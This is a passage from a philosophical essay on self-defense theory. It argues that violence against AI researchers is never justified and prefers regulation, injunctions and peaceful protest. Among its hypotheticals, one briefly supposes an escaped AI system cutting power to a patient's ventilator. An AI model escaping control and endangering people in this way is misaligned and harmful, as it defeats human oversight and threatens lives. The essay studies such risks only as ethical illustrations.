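Quong can explain, without measuring anyone's contribution, why the helper is liable and the researcher is not. Pouring water over a man while someone else holds him down wrongs him unless he lacks a right not to be drowned. Publishing a training method wrongs nobody if the risk is small enough and the benefits are widespread enough. A defender of the moral responsibility account can say that the helper is far more responsible because he can see the man drowning. That is plausible, but it relies on degrees of responsibility, and the moral responsibility account already lets very slight responsibility make the careful driver liable to be killed. Quong's account seems to explain the difference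 between the helper and the researcher better.

Another worry is that people who contribute nothing to a threat may be liable because they belong to the group that poses it. Bazargan considers a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery in which the gang threatens to kill a witness. Bazargan thinks the lookout may be liable even though the robbery would have gone ahead without him, because he joined it intending to do his part. The early researcher never joined the AI company, but a receptionist there does intend to do her part in a shared project. Unlike the lookout, though, who joined a crime against other people, she took a job answering the telephone at a business whose staff are mostly trying to make something useful.

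### Projects that only look dangerous

Quong considers Albert liable in Albert's Bluff, the case of the unloaded gun. He argues that when Betty has to decide, the facts might be identical to those in a case where Albert means to murder her. Christie points out that Quong must mean the facts other than Albert's intentions.

Christie then describes a person who would look the same to a defender as the innocent twin but differs from him morally. Suppose the killer's twin knows that his brother is at large and that the authorities have warned Resident, but knocks on the door anyway to frighten him. Quong can say that only the malicious twin is liable, because only he had evidence that he would look like a murderer, but Resident cannot tell which twin is at his door.

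Other philosophers, including McMahan and Frowe, think bluffers are liable because bluffers culpably create a situation in which somebody has to be harmed. Clark thinks bluffers are not liable, because they keep the right not to be harmed and lose only its perks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these perks include permission to fight back and other people's help in defending themselves.

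The disagreement matters if someone knows that the gun is empty. If Albert has kept his right, that easily explains why this person would wrong him by shooting him. Quong needs another explanation, most naturally that shooting Albert is unnecessary.

An AI company could bluff too. Suppose it tells a government that its system will shut down the power grid unless the company gets a contract, though the system can't do this. If officials believed the threat and wrecked the company's servers to protect the grid, the company could hardly ask for compensation. Quong would say that those responsible for the bluff had become liable to the loss, and Clark would say that they had lost the standing to claim compensation for it.

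Most alarming projects are not bluffs. A company may tell investors that its next model could end civilization when its own tests show that the model struggles with simple tasks like booking a flight. This is dishonest and may frighten people, but the company has not told anyone that it is about to hurt them. Other projects look dangerous only because outsiders know little about them, and their builders resemble the innocent twin.

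Bolinger's account of signals of aggression helps to separate these cases. On this account, people must be able to predict and avoid giving such a signal, and the defender must have made a reasonable effort to get better evidence and have none that undermines the signal. The woman in an alley meets these conditions when a man rushes at her, since she has no time to ask what he wants. Someone who hears that a company is building a large data center doesn't meet them, because nobody regards renting computers as a sign of attack, and there are months to ask questions, demand an audit or talk to people who work there. So on Bolinger's approach, the builders of a project that merely looks dangerous keep their rights against harm.

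### Necessity, proportionality and the prospect of success

Quong (2013), in *Proportionality in Defensive Harm*, writes that a person's liability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it to be permissible to harm her. For example, harming a liable person can be wrong because of its effects on third parties.

The harm must also be proportionate, which is why the guest with the flamethrower may not use it to avoid a slap. Many philosophers think a person is liable to more harm the more responsible or blameworthy she is for the threat. Quong thinks the amount depends on how stringent the threatened right is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Frank, whose friends have secretly put alcohol in his drinks, and Gary, who is sober. Each threatens to commit the same assault. Quong finds it counterintuitive that a defender would be allowed to hurt Gary more than Frank.

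If he is right, being blameless does not reduce the amount of defensive harm a developer is liable to. Few rights are more stringent than the right not to be killed, so proportionality would do little to protect a liable person who was about to kill somebody, and her protection would have to come mainly from other requirements.

Defensive harm must be necessary. A defender with several options must compare how much harm each would do and how likely each is to work. In a case called Jump, a gunman chases his victim to the edge of a cliff, unaware that the victim has a parachute. Since the victim can float to safety at little risk, he should not shoot the gunman.

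Philosophers disagree about whether shooting the gunman would *wrong* him or would be wrong for some other reason. Quong and Joanna Firth think it would wrong him, because an attacker forfeits only some of his protection. He keeps a humanitarian right that others not seriously harm him when they can avoid it with little burden to themselves. So on Quong's account, someone who unnecessarily hurt a liable developer would violate a right the developer still had.

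*Necessity and Other-Defense* (Eggert 2024) argues that whether one person may use defensive force can also depend on whether somebody else is likely to stop the same threat less harmfully. For example, a passer-by who could stop a mugger only by shooting him should not shoot if a police officer is about to restrain the mugger.

Defensive harm must also have a real prospect of averting the threat. If a poisoner has already given her victim a fatal dose for which there is no antidote, killing the poisoner would protect nobody, so it cannot be justified as defense, however guilty she is.

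### Violence against AI researchers

Violence against people who work on AI does not come close to meeting these conditions, whichever theory of liability is correct.

The threat is uncertain and not imminent. Informed people's estimates of the danger differ enormously, and nobody can say that a particular researcher's work will kill anyone. Even on the moral responsibility account, which makes liability easier to incur than Quong's account does, the researcher is at most like the careful driver who is still looking for her car keys. Frowe thinks that driver is liable once her car is about to hit someone, but denies that anybody may use force to stop her from taking the trip.

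Harming a researcher would not avert the threat either. Thousands of people in many countries do similar work and share much of what they learn, and a company can replace an employee. In Bathtub, likewise, there would still have been enough water even if ten helpers had walked away. Violence would probably also increase the danger. Companies would become more secretive, researchers would find it harder to voice doubts, and the public would associate concern about AI with violence.

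Attacking a researcher to frighten her colleagues into stopping would wrong the colleagues too, and there is no good reason to expect it to end work on which governments and companies spend so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which it seems permissible to harm one person to stop a threat that another poses. Two people have each hired a hit man to kill the same victim, who can survive only by using each of them as a shield against the other's assassin. But both of them are trying to have him murdered, and he will die within moments if he does nothing, whereas a researcher is not trying to kill anybody.

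People can also reduce the risk in less harmful ways, such as campaigning for laws, going to court, supporting independent testing, reporting what they have seen inside a company, or persuading researchers to refuse dangerous work. These methods are slow and may fail. But a defender may use a more harmful method only if it is sufficiently more likely to work, and violence against researchers is not.

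A few philosophers defend resistance that cannot succeed. If murderers have surrounded a man and will certainly kill him, many people think he may shoot one or two of them before he dies. Some writers say he is defending his honor, and others say he is protesting against the wrong. Neither explanation supports attacking an AI researcher. The surrounded man shoots people who are already attacking him, and he has no other way to stand up for himself. People who object to AI development can protest without hurting anyone.

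On Quong's account, a person who assaults a researcher because he believes she has forfeited her rights is acting on the premise that she has no right against being harmed. If that premise is false, he becomes liable himself, however sincere he is. She may defend herself, and others may intervene on her side.

### Defending oneself against someone who is not liable

Quong's theory does allow some defensive harm to people who have forfeited no rights. Each person may give extra weight to his own life, a permission philosophers call a personal prerogative. This prerogative lets Pedestrian use the grenade, and it lets a person at the bottom of a well defend himself against someone the wind has blown in on top of him. So when Quong says that a person isn't liable, he leaves open whether her potential victim may use force against her.

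The falling person may fight back, and so may the careful driver. Strangers have no such permission, although some philosophers extend a similar one to people defending their family and friends.

Critics ask why such a permission would stop at self-defense. If I may kill an innocent person to save my own life, perhaps I may also trample an innocent person who is blocking the exit from a fire, or eat a baby to avoid starving. Quong answers with further limits, including a ban on wrongly using people as a means of saving oneself. Philosophers still disagree about whether those limits rule out enough.

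Suppose a blameless technician is about to enter a command that, unknown to her, will let an escaped AI system cut the power to a patient's ventilator. The patient can save himself only by knocking her hand away from the keyboard, which will sprain her wrist. Quong's prerogative would let him do this even if she isn't liable, because he may give extra weight to his own life. That extra weight can justify only force that helps avert a threat to his life, so the prerogative would not let him go to her house the year before and hurt her in case she one day entered such a command.

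### Laws, court orders and protest

Governments do not have to show that anyone is liable to defensive harm before they regulate AI. People owe taxes even if they have never threatened anyone, speed limits bind drivers who have never endangered anyone, and a city may require a restaurant to pass inspections even if its food has never made anyone ill.

The same is true of a law that requires safety tests before a company trains a more capable model. A researcher with excellent evidence that her system is safe has not lost any rights, but she can still have a duty to show that evidence to an inspector. The burden on her is small, other people cannot see her evidence, and a mistake could kill them. A risk far too small to justify force against anyone may still be large enough to justify the tests.

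A judge can issue an injunction that halts a training run until the company has fixed its safeguards, and need not find that the engineers have forfeited anything. The order may cost the company a great deal of money, so the judge needs a good reason for it, and the company should be able to appeal. If the company defies the order, officials can fine it or cut off its computers. The company's duty to obey a legitimate court justifies these measures, but officials should still use no more force than they need.

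Peaceful protest needs even less justification. A researcher has a right not to be injured or have her family threatened, but she has no right to admiration for her work or silence about its dangers. Protesters may stand outside her office and ask her to resign, even if she is as blameless as the voter and the doctor.
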